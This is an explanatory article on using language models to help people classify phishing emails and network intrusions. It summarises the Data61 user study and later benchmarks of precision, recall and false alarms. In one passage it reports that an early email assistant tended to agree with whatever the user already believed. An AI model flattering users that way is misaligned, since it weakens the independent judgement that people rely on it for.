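# Language models as assistants for phishing-email classification and network intrusion detection

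## The two tasks and how answers are scored

Phishing-email classification means deciding whether an email is an attempt to trick its recipient. Network intrusion detection means deciding whether activity on a computer network is part of an attack. Organisations have long relied on special-purpose software and human analysts for both tasks, and now also use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer a written prompt with text. A language model is an assistant when a person consults it before deciding, rather than letting it act alone.

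In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at Data61, a research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, gave non-experts an assistant for each task. Both tasks require deciding whether something is malicious or harmless, but the evidence is very different. An email is mostly ordinary language, and most people have seen a suspicious one, while network data comes as tables of measurements that few people outside the field read.

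### What happens to a reported email and a network alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, reviews alerts and responds to attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes its usual tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort the incoming alerts. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for intruders who have not triggered an alert. In the university SOC studied in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), most of the analysts were students working 10 to 20 hours a week. They reviewed alerts, gathered evidence from logs and security tools, decided whether the activity was benign or needed escalation, and recorded the result in a ticket.

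A suspicious email reaches the SOC when an employee reports it or the mail system raises an alert. At the company in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), staff reported emails by pressing a button, and a commercial appliance then analysed them a second time. It ran slower checks than the main filter, such as following links, and used more aggressive settings. It could also reply to the employee, saying whether the email was malicious.

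An analyst checks more than the email itself. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) includes an expert-written playbook of 19 steps for alerts from a mail gateway. The analyst first identifies the recipient and collects the emails that person received within two days of the alert. The analyst then looks up each outside sender, domain, link and attachment in threat feeds, which list addresses and files already linked to attacks, and searches the past week for everyone else who received email from the same sender. In the remaining steps, the analyst looks for signs that the recipient fell for the email: a foreign sign-in soon after delivery, a new inbox rule, or an unfamiliar program running on the recipient's computer. An assistant that receives only the message lacks most of this evidence.

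Monitoring software generates network alerts. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), other software then filters, ranks and groups them before an analyst opens one. The tier 1 analyst closes the alert or escalates it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a wrong dismissal lets the attack continue, since a closed alert may never be looked at again, while a wrong escalation takes up the time of more senior staff.

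Many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate. Of the 1,247 alerts in their test sample, 1,022 were benign, and 433 of those recorded only a successful login to a mail server.

### The evidence in an email

*PiMRef* (2025) defines a phishing email as one whose sender deceives the recipient about who sent it, in order to get a reply, a click on an unsafe link or a phone call. Evidence of this deception can appear in five places.

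- The sender line holds a display name and an address. One email in the study by Tariq and colleagues claimed to come from PayPal, but the address ended in sypal.com.
- The headers are lines of technical data that mail programs usually hide. Each server that relays the email adds a "Received" line, and the receiving server can record authentication results there.
- The body carries the pretext and the request. The supposed PayPal email told its reader that the account had limited access and threatened to close it.
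- A link has visible text and a real destination, and the two can differ. Shang et al. (2026), in *PhishSigma++*, give the example of a link that looks like a corporate address and leads to the attacker's domain.
- An attachment has a name, a type and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. An analyst can look up the hash without opening the file.

Attackers control some of these parts more than others. Shang et al. assume an attacker who can freely reword the prose but cannot alter the "Received" lines that relays add, and cannot remove the link without defeating the email's purpose.

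Email authentication, which rests on three standards, also stops only some phishing. SPF checks whether the sending server has the domain owner's permission, DKIM checks a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the domain owner tell receiving servers what to do with failures. Together they can stop an attacker who forges a company's exact domain. They do not stop one who registers a similar domain and sends properly authenticated email from it, because a pass only shows which domain sent the email. *PiMRef* reports that only 10% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, forged the sender address.

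In the phishing task, then, the model receives some or all of these parts as text and answers "phishing" or "legitimate".

### The evidence in a flow record

A flow record is one row of measurements summarising a network connection. Routers and other devices export these records in standard formats, chiefly NetFlow and IPFIX. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) explains that a record groups packets by source and destination address, source and destination port, and protocol, then adds statistics. The record leaves out packet contents. Encryption hides much of that content, and privacy rules and traffic volumes make the rest hard to inspect.

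The record in this table is invented, and real ones often have many more fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP | The rules the two machines used to exchange packets |
| Destination port | 22 | The numbered service contacted; 22 is normally SSH, used for remote login |
| Duration | 2.1 s | Time from the first packet to the last |
| Packets sent | 18 | Packets from the machine that opened the connection |
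| Packets returned | 17 | Packets in the other direction |
| Bytes sent | 2,300 | Data from the machine that opened the connection |
| Bytes returned | 2,900 | Data in the other direction |
| Mean gap | 62 ms | Average time between one packet and the next |

This row could come from an attacker's program trying a stolen password or from a company's backup script logging in with an expired one. One row isn't enough to tell which, but hundreds of similar rows from one source within a minute would make an attack more likely. In the intrusion task, the model receives one or more such rows and answers "attack" or "normal", sometimes adding the type of attack.

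Researchers mostly test this on public datasets, and three families recur.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra used a commercial traffic generator to create the UNSW-NB15 dataset, which mixes normal activity with nine types of synthetic attack. Each row describes one network flow with 47 features, according to *NBcoded* (2021), plus two label columns that mark the flow as normal or attack and name the attack type.

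The CIC-IDS family consists mainly of the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* and its successor, *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, a joint project with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. Each row describes one network flow with more than 80 features and a label, which is either benign or the name of an attack. The labels come from matching each flow against the schedule of attacks that the researchers ran.

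*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) introduced NSL-KDD, a reduced version of an older dataset of simulated traffic in which about 78% of the training rows were duplicates. Each row describes one connection using 41 features and is labeled as normal or as a named attack.

### How a language model does the work

The simplest method is prompting, in which someone gives the model an instruction and the email or flow record as text, then reads the verdict from its reply. A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples, while a few-shot prompt contains a few. Prompting requires no training, so a team can start the same day.

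In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant material, such as threat reports or the history of a sender's domain, and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Habibzadeh and colleagues credit this method with reducing invented facts and compensating for missing specialist knowledge. With agents, the model itself chooses which lookups to run.

To fine-tune a model, developers take one that has already learned from general text and train it further on emails or flow records with known labels, which adjusts its internal parameters. They often use a small model such as BERT and add a final layer that outputs a label instead of a paragraph. Such a classifier ordinarily returns one of its labels every time, so it doesn't hedge the way a model that writes free text can.

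Habibzadeh and colleagues reviewed 138 articles and found that fine-tuning and prompting were the most common methods. Fine-tuning suited specialised work such as detecting network intrusions, while prompting was better suited to the more general tasks of analysis and response.

Any of these has to compete with older tools that are cheap and fast:

- Email filters such as SpamBayes and SpamAssassin score a message by its words or by its sender's reputation.
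- Signature tools such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with written descriptions of known attacks.
- Boosted trees, a standard classifier for tables, add up many small decision trees; XGBoost is a common version, and *ContextBuddy* (2025) uses it to predict alert types from their features.

### Scoring a two-way decision

When every answer is one of two verdicts, each item has four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a model judges 200 emails, 50 of which are phishing.

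| | Really phishing | Really legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "phishing" | 40 true positives (TP) | 24 false positives (FP) |
| Model answers "legitimate" | 10 false negatives (FN) | 126 true negatives (TN) |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. Five measures follow from the four counts.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 166 / 200 = 83% |
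| Precision | Share of flagged items that are malicious | TP / (TP + FP) | 40 / 64 = 62.5% |
| Recall | Share of malicious items that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 80 / 114 = 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless items that the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 24 / 150 = 16% |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that are flagged. Here the model flags 16% of legitimate emails, but 37.5% of the emails it flags are legitimate, so precision is 62.5%. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are malicious.

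Accuracy is the most familiar measure but often the least useful. The version of UNSW-NB15 in the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* has 2,365,424 flows, of which 5.4% are attacks. A program that labeled every flow "normal" would be 94.6% accurate but have zero recall, because it would catch no attacks. F1 guards against this because it stays low unless precision and recall are both reasonably high. However, it ignores true negatives and gives misses and false alarms the same weight, which a SOC may not want.

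### When there is no verdict

Language models do not always give a verdict. In reply to one question about an email, the assistant in the phishing study wrote, "I will not make any definitive conclusions about the legitimacy of this email". Tariq and colleagues coded replies as correct, incorrect or inconclusive, and put replies like this one in the last category. An answer is inconclusive if no verdict can be taken from it, because the model hedges, refuses or returns unusable output.

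The table of four outcomes has nowhere to put such an answer. Its rows assume that the model said "phishing" or "legitimate", and here it said neither. Medical researchers have the same trouble with blurred scans and borderline blood tests, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a third row. Suppose a second model judges the same 200 emails:

| | Really phishing | Really legitimate |
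|---|---|---|
| Model answers "phishing" | 36 | 20 |
| No verdict | 6 | 14 |
| Model answers "legitimate" | 8 | 116 |

This model gives a verdict on 180 of the 200 emails (90% coverage), and 152 of those verdicts are correct. Its accuracy is 84.4% on those 180 emails, slightly better than the first model's 83%, but 76% on all 200, which is clearly worse. The cautious medical convention gives the lower figure because it counts an inconclusive result as a miss when the disease is present and as a false alarm when it is absent.

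Leaving the middle row out can also make the test easier. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) separates results that nobody can interpret from results that fall between positive and negative. A garbled reply from a language model resembles an unreadable scan, and a hedged one resembles a borderline reading. Borderline patients tend to be the hard cases, so a study that drops them may overstate the diagnostic test's accuracy. The same would happen with emails if the model hedged mostly on the difficult ones.

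## An experiment with one assistant for each task

In the Data61 experiment, the email assistant's answers were correct 79% of the time and the traffic assistant's 56%. Most of that gap came from traffic answers with no verdict rather than wrong ones. People scored higher on both tasks with an assistant than without one, but the experiment was too small to show how much of the improvement came from the assistant.

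### What the participants did

Of the experiment's 58 participants, 34 judged six emails each, three alone and three with an assistant. Some worked alone first, and the rest started with the assistant. The other 24 participants judged four samples of network traffic each, two alone and then two with an assistant. They knew more about the subject than the email group did, but they still found the task hard.

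Participants typed whatever questions they liked into a chat and made the final decision themselves. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about the assistant.

### The two assistants

The experiment used Llama2-7B for email because it handles ordinary language well and needs little computing power. For network traffic it used GPT-4, which the researchers considered better at complex reasoning and which could run its own analysis code.

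| | Email assistant | Traffic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta | GPT-4, used through ChatGPT |
| Evidence | The email's header and body, with links and some addresses masked | One unlabelled sample and a file of labelled past samples |
| Main instruction | Quote the exact part of the email that supports each answer | Treat every sample as an intrusion unless the evidence shows otherwise |

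Masking the links hid their destinations, which are some of the most useful evidence in a phishing email. The assistant also had no staff directory. One participant wanted to ask whether a sender or recipient belonged to their organisation, but did not know what information the assistant had.

In early trials, the email model tended to agree with whatever the person already thought. The researchers write that they therefore told it to reach its own conclusions, but the prompt in their appendix doesn't include that instruction.

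The traffic prompt is much longer. It gives the model the role of "SentinelBot", a calm and methodical helper for SOC analysts that does not rush to conclusions. According to the prompt, the sample has a good chance of being an intrusion, possibly of a type missing from the labelled file, so the model should not rely only on past data or easily trust any classifier's output. The model should also avoid missing intrusions, "but not at the cost of false positives", and suggest further analyses that it could run. A hedged answer satisfies most of these instructions better than a plain "normal" or "attack" does.

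### Correct, inconclusive and incorrect answers

The researchers coded 138 pairs of questions and replies from the email task and 48 sessions from the traffic task.

| Answer | Email | Traffic | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 56% | −23 |
| Inconclusive | 12% | 31% | +19 |
| Incorrect | 9% | 13% | +4 |

The traffic assistant answered correctly less often than the email assistant by 23 percentage points, 19 of which were due to additional inconclusive answers. Its percentages correspond to about 27 correct, 15 inconclusive and 6 incorrect answers in 48 sessions. At the email assistant's rates, 48 sessions would have produced about 6 inconclusive and 4 incorrect answers. Of the answers that gave a verdict, about 90% were correct on email and 81% on traffic.

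The boundary of the inconclusive category is a matter of judgement, because it depends on how definite a reply is. One researcher coded the conversations, and another independently coded a random 36% of them, with 90% agreement. They disagreed mostly about how definite the reply was and what kind of analysis the participant wanted.

The questions also differed between the tasks. On email, 49% of questions were requests for a classification, such as whether the message was phishing, and another 39% were about a particular part of the message. Traffic participants mostly asked for analysis, and some wanted the assistant to look for anomalies or run a method such as isolation forest, which picks out unusual rows in a table. Only one asked for a simple classification. Another asked whether traffic was higher than usual, which the assistant could answer well without saying whether the sample was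 an attack. Some of the extra inconclusive answers may therefore reflect what people asked.

Even when the email assistant gave a verdict, it often did so tentatively. Almost all its replies (98%) pointed to specific parts of the email, but only 49% used definite wording.

Participants reacted differently to hedged answers. One email participant said that the recommendations sometimes added up to "it might be or it might not be", but didn't mind because they mainly wanted information for their own decision. A traffic participant found the same kind of answer unhelpful because they had to ask further questions to find out whether the sample was an intrusion or a normal event.

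### Scores with and without the assistant

The researchers also scored the models alone, the people alone, and the people working with an assistant.

| Task | Who judged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Model alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Email | People alone | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Email | People with the assistant | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Traffic | Model alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
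| Traffic | People alone | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Traffic | People with the assistant | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On both tasks, people with an assistant had a higher F1 than either people alone or the model alone. The biggest gain was in recall on network traffic, where people caught 75% of attacks with the assistant and 59% without it. The researchers conclude that assistants help most when a task is beyond people's intuition.

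The model-alone scores are based on only six emails. If Llama2-7B judged each email once, its scores mean that it flagged all three phishing emails and two of the three legitimate ones. It is surprising that a model that flags emails so readily would help people raise fewer false alarms, which is the benefit that the researchers emphasise for email. People may have used its comments on senders and wording without accepting its verdict, or they may have looked at each email more carefully. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no group that took a second look without an assistant.

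The benefit is also small. The precision and recall of people judging email alone are consistent with their having caught 93 phishing emails, missed 9 and wrongly flagged 35 legitimate ones. That is 102 judgements of phishing emails, too many for the half of the task that people did alone, so the "alone" scores probably include first answers that people gave before consulting the assistant. If half the emails were legitimate, people wrongly flagged about 34% of the legitimate ones alone and about 30% with help. A four-point difference could easily be chance in a sample this small.

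The gain on network traffic is larger but also uncertain. Alone, people caught about 24 of 41 attacks. With the assistant, they caught three-quarters, which could mean as few as 18 of 24. The researchers report no significance test for the gain, and these numbers do not rule out chance. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone in this group judged two samples alone before getting the assistant.

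Practice also makes it harder to tell whether people learned from the assistant, as the researchers claim. In the email task, scores tended to rise from the earlier emails to the later ones, whether people had the assistant for the first half or the second. The researchers read the improvement of people who began with help and then worked alone as a sign of learning, but those people had also practiced on three emails by then.

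### When people followed the advice

In the email task, people were more likely to follow the assistant's advice when its wording was definite. A logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, gave a coefficient of 1.57 for definite wording (p = 0.026). This means the odds of following the advice were about 4.8 times as high. The p-value implies a wide margin of error, from roughly 1.2 to 19 times, so the data support a link between definite wording and agreement but leave its strength uncertain.

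The link also does not prove that the wording persuaded anyone, because the researchers did not vary the wording at random. An obvious phishing email could lead the model to answer firmly and the person to reach the same verdict independently. A better test would give people firm and tentative versions of the same advice about the same email.

The researchers also counted cases in which advice changed a person's answer, or should have.

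| What happened | Email | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The person was wrong and switched to the assistant's correct answer | 14 | 14 |
| The person was right and switched to the assistant's wrong answer | 3 | 5 |
| The person was wrong and ignored the assistant's correct answer | 8 | 6 |

Helpful corrections outnumbered harmful ones on both tasks, for a net gain of 11 correct answers in 102 assisted judgements on email and 9 in 48 on traffic. People who were wrong accepted the assistant's correct answer in 14 of 22 email cases and 14 of 20 traffic cases.

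The counts do not show how often bad advice misled people, because they leave out those who received a wrong answer and correctly rejected it. At least one traffic participant did this. They thought a sample was an intrusion, but the assistant called it normal while pointing out some fairly suspicious values. The participant noticed the conflict and trusted their own judgement. An email participant instead worried that, as a non-expert, they had let the assistant change their mind too easily.

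The researchers write that people "consistently aligned with confident predictions—even when incorrect". The eight harmful switches show that this can happen, but they are too few to establish a consistent pattern. People can also trust an assistant too little, as in the 14 cases where they ignored good advice, which the researchers attribute partly to tentative wording.

### Why the two tasks are hard to compare

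The researchers suggest that the traffic assistant did worse because network data has noisier features and is more ambiguous. They did not test this explanation, and the model, its instructions, its tools, the participants and their questions also differed between the tasks.

Some of these differences should have favoured the traffic task. GPT-4 is more capable than Llama2-7B, it could run code and consult labelled examples, and the people using it had more relevant background. It still gave fewer correct answers, which is some evidence that the traffic task was harder.

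The instructions and the questions probably had the opposite effect. The traffic prompt discouraged the model from calling anything normal and cautioned it against relying too much on past data or classifiers. Participants then asked mainly for analysis. Both could increase inconclusive answers, which make up most of the gap. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 hedged because the data was ambiguous or because the prompt and users rarely called for a verdict. Running the same model on both tasks, with matching instructions and a required final answer, would help separate these causes.

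The small number of items is another problem. The 138 email replies concern only six emails, an average of 23 replies each. The 48 traffic sessions concern at most four samples, an average of at least 12 sessions each. A single confusing sample could have produced most of the 15 inconclusive traffic answers. Repeated questions about one sample show how the assistant's replies vary, but not how it would handle other traffic.

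Both models also date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would be right. The experiment is still useful as an example of how people use advice that is sometimes hedged or wrong.

### False alarms and misses on traffic

The researchers' account of the traffic assistant's mistakes does not match its scores. In an appendix, they write that its common failures included mistaking rare but harmless traffic for intrusions, and they blame the cautious prompt. But GPT-4 alone had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5, which means it raised no false alarms and missed half the attacks.

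Both could be true if the appendix describes the conversations with participants, since the scores measure the model on its own. The model can give different answers about the same sample when asked different questions. But the researchers do not give the number of false alarms in the conversations, so readers cannot check their description against the 13% of answers that were incorrect.

In an earlier simulation, a single assistant made both kinds of error. In *A2C*, Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 SentinelBot four samples from KDD Cup 99, the dataset from which NSL-KDD derives. On its own, the assistant correctly recognised an ordinary normal sample but called a rare normal one an intrusion. It also called an intrusion normal, and for a rare intrusion it advised caution without giving a verdict.

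The simulation had no human participants. GPT-4 also played three security analysts with different levels of experience, who discussed samples with SentinelBot. The best pairs scored 85.7% on seven types of unfamiliar attack, but Tariq and colleagues gave half a point for advising caution. A pair could therefore reach that score with five correct verdicts and two cautions, which would be 71% if only correct verdicts counted.

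Both tests are too small to establish which error is more common, but they show that a model told to suspect everything can still miss an attack.

### Later work and similar experiments

The Data61 experiment appears to have no later journal or conference version and no direct replication. The team's project page, CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, lists five publications, and the experiment is not among them. In a separate field trial, CSIRO found that 45 working analysts mostly used GPT-4 for routine tasks and made the judgement calls themselves.

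*The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025), the closest independent test, found no improvement in accuracy. All 295 participants judged the same four emails, and 140 of them had a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The others formed a separate control group, which avoids the practice problem. Accuracy was 72.5% without the chatbot and 70.8% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.50).

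The researchers chose two emails that GPT-3.5 had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified. One of the misclassified emails was a genuine Amazon message that asked for the last two digits of a payment card, and the model had labelled it spam. Only 28.2% of the control group and 19.4% of the chatbot group recognised it as legitimate. This difference fits the idea that bad advice reinforces a mistake people already tend to make, but it was also not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The other misclassified email was a spam job offer that the model had labelled legitimate, yet about 96% of each group identified it correctly.

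This test has its own weaknesses. Morales Flores and colleagues chose two emails that the chatbot had misclassified, which made it less accurate than it would be on an ordinary mix. They also let participants select several labels and counted an answer as correct if at least one was right. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that having an assistant always helps.

It also weakens the case that people learn from these assistants. People with the chatbot reported learning something new about 37.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% in the control group, but they were no more accurate. In the Data61 experiment, 40% of traffic participants and 15% of email participants reported learning a significant amount. These answers show that people found the explanations informative, but not that they got better at the task.

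A much smaller study, *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), suggests the opposite. It compared 11 master's students working alone with 10 who could use any language model they liked. In one question, 18% of the unaided group recognised a legitimate message as legitimate, compared with 88% of the group with a model. This matches the Data61 claim that assistants reduce false alarms on email, but the result comes from one message and two small groups that the researchers did not recruit at random.

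The quality of the advice may explain part of the disagreement. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) gave 489 people generic advice, perfect advice about the specific email, or realistic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Specific advice helped more than generic advice, but inaccurate advice could make people less accurate. An assistant can therefore be useful on one set of emails and harmful on another, depending on how often it is right.

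Users' opinions of a tool are not a reliable measure of its effect. Among Data61 participants, 79% rated their experience as good or excellent on the email task and 90% did so on the traffic task. But *Lending a Hand* (Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues, 2026) tested anti-phishing support systems with 453 people, who considered them helpful even though the systems made no significant difference to accuracy. The email's context, such as the contact list, and hovering over links had stronger effects. The Data61 email assistant had neither a contact list nor the real links.

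## How a language model judges an email, and how often it is right

Recent language models catch nearly all the phishing in old public email collections. On newer test emails, their results vary widely, largely because some models flag far more legitimate mail than others. In one test of 11 models, the false-alarm rate ranged from below 1% to above 80%, depending on the model and its instructions.

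### From message to verdict

In this invented example, Dana pays invoices at a small manufacturer and reports an email that appears to come from a supplier, Marlow Freight. The last two columns show which parts the model receives in two common set-ups.

| Part of the email | Content | Subject and body only | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Invoice 20817 overdue, account on hold from today | Yes | Yes |
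| Body | Asks Dana to sign in and confirm her company's bank details | Yes | Yes |
| Sender | Marlow Freight Accounts, at marlowfreight-billing.example | No | Yes |
| Link destination | A sign-in page at secure-docs-login.example | No | Yes |
| Attachment name | Invoice_20817.pdf | No | Yes |
| Text inside the PDF | A new account number for payments | No | No |
| Authentication results | SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass | No | No |

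Software first has to extract these parts from the message file, which often stores them in encoded form. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models*, Lee (2025) removed most of the HTML, the code that controls an email's layout, but kept link destinations and image addresses. Otherwise the model would receive a link's text, such as "View invoice", but not its destination. Lee also shortened long links and used only emails of 500 to 2,000 characters, so that each fitted easily into a prompt.

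The software then builds the prompt, usually as a system prompt containing standing instructions and a user prompt containing the email, with each part of the email labelled, for example "SUBJECT" or "FROM". Lee instructed the model to act as a cybersecurity expert and analyse the subject, body, sender and links.

Lee asked for the answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. For Dana's email, the reply might be:

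```
{"Is_Phishing": true,
 "Risk": "High",
 "Social_Engineering_Elements": ["urgency", "impersonation"],
 "Actions": ["Do not sign in", "Phone the supplier"],
 "Reason": "The link leads to a domain unrelated to the sender."}
```

The program takes the verdict from the first field and can show the rest to Dana or an analyst. Models write their replies in order, so in this format the reason comes after the verdict and may not describe how the model reached it.

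Other studies ask the model for little more than a label. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) asked for "YES" or "NO" after the word "Phishing", followed by a short justification. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) asked for a 1 to proceed with the email or a 0 to block it. A program then searches the reply for the label and fails if the model writes a paragraph instead. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.2 gave no readable label in 9 of 18,000 replies, while Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave none in 3,633. Litvak's software tried again and used two other models to interpret the unclear replies.

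### Evidence outside the message

Even with the full input, the model lacks evidence that could settle Dana's case. Suppose the attacker registered the sender's domain nine days ago. The model's training data is older than that, so it can judge the domain only by its name. A registration record would give the domain's age, and a threat feed might already list the domain, but software has to look these up and add the results to the prompt.

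Authentication results are easier to supply because they are already in the headers, and *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a tool that reads them. A model that receives only the visible address cannot tell whether the message passed authentication. *A Gmail-Based Phishing Detection Prototype for Nigerian Fintech Emails* (2026) has the same weakness because its software compares the visible address with a list of known domains, which does not authenticate the sender. The results would not help much in Dana's case, since the attacker owns the look-alike domain.

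The model also has no record of whether Dana's company buys from Marlow Freight, or which address Marlow's invoices normally come from. Past emails or a supplier list would provide this information. An urgent invoice from a regular supplier's usual address is much less suspicious than the same words from a stranger.

The model also can't see the new account number inside the PDF if the prompt contains only the file's name. PDF and image attachments are common in phishing. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) found 138,992 emails with PDFs and 188,821 with images in a collection of real phishing reported over 13 months. Software can extract the text of a PDF and add it to the prompt, or pass an image to a model that accepts images.

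Lee proposes checking every link with VirusTotal, a service that reports whether security tools flag an address as malicious, and giving the model the report. Litvak also recommends adding outside checks, including looking up the domain's age and opening the link in an isolated environment. Neither measured how much these additions would improve accuracy.

### Recent models on full emails

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six of the newest models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the sender, subject, body and links of each email. All six caught every phishing email sampled from seven old public collections, such as CEAS-08 and SpamAssassin.

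The scoring was generous, however. Tan and colleagues counted a phishing email as caught whether the model chose to report it, archive it, ignore it or unsubscribe. A model could therefore score perfectly while treating some of the phishing as ordinary advertising. The collections are also mostly from before 2010, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how well a model would catch the phishing people receive now.

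Litvak used newer material and measured false alarms. The test had 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all of them, but the phishing emails contained real malicious links from current feeds. Each of the 11 models judged every email under ten system prompts. Six were general, ranging from a role that put security first to one that put efficiency first. Three more told the model to compare the sender's domain with the domains of the links, some with added warnings about deceptive content. The tenth addressed a particular kind of attack.

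| Model | Recall, average of general prompts | False-alarm rate, average of general prompts | Recall, best domain-matching prompt | False-alarm rate, best domain-matching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 96.4% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 25.0% | 96.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 93.7% | 3.8% |

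With the general prompts, catching more phishing mostly meant flagging more legitimate emails too. On average, the 11 models caught 93% of phishing emails but flagged 57% of legitimate ones with the security-first prompt, compared with 45% and 26% with the efficiency-first prompt. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, missed anywhere from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on the prompt. The results of a test that uses a single prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

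In a separate experiment, Litvak varied the system prompt and the user prompt independently. With a neutral user prompt, a security-focused system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8% to 98.5%. Adding security wording to the user prompt as well lowered recall to 85.7%.

The domain-matching results look much better, but they depend on an unusual feature of the test. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the links led to the sender's own domain. Real senders often link to shared documents, video meetings and other outside services. When Litvak tried one of the domain-matching prompts on 100 other legitimate emails with links to outside domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. Litvak also chose each model's best prompt using the same emails that produced the scores, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

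### What the sender, links and attachments add

PhishFuzzer is a dataset for measuring how much the extra fields help. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, began with 3,300 emails labelled phishing, spam or valid. A language model then rewrote each one six times, in three lengths and with either well-known or made-up organisations. The shortest rewrites had 4 to 8 sentences and the longest had 25 to 40. The dataset contains 23,100 emails, including the originals.

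Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each classified every email twice, first with only the subject and body, then with the sender, links and attachment names as well.

| Model | Input | Accuracy, three classes | Phishing F1 | Spam F1 | Originals with all seven versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Subject and body | 68.8% | 0.893 | 0.387 | 52.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Full | 68.4% | 0.917 | 0.310 | 55.3% |
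| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Subject and body | 73.3% | 0.939 | 0.428 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full | 73.1% | 0.958 | 0.383 | 62.9% |

The extra fields improved phishing detection for both models. Qwen classified 1,190 phishing emails as valid when it had only the subject and body, and 882 when it had the full input. For Gemini, the number fell from 33 to 13. Gemini also classified fewer valid emails as phishing, down from 398 (about 5% of valid emails) to 215 (about 3%).

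Overall accuracy still fell slightly, because both models became worse at recognising spam. With the full input, Qwen identified only 19% of the spam and Gemini 25%, and both labelled most of the rest valid. An unwanted advertisement from a real company has a genuine sender and genuine links, so the added fields can make it look more acceptable. Whether it counts as spam also depends on what the recipient wants. For a team that only needs to find phishing, mistaking spam for valid email matters far less than the low overall accuracy suggests.

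Some of the improvement on phishing may come from how Toth and colleagues built the dataset. Many of the public emails had lost their links and attachment names, so Gemini 2.5 Flash made up replacements. The instructions it was given allowed only look-alike or invented domains in phishing emails, but allowed real company domains in spam and valid emails. A model could therefore tell whether an email was phishing from the domain alone more often than it could with real mail.

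Qwen was less accurate on the rewritten emails, while Gemini's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to two percentage points. Toth and colleagues do not give separate results for each length or type of name, so it is unclear which changes lowered Qwen's accuracy. Even Gemini classified all seven versions correctly for fewer than two-thirds of the original emails, although much of that inconsistency involved spam.

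### Differences between prompted models

Lee's comparison shows how much models can differ when they receive the same instructions. Four models judged 6,866 emails, of which 71% were phishing.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.0% | 4.7% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 15.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 38.7% | 88.3% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 99.9% | 68.1% | 80.5% |

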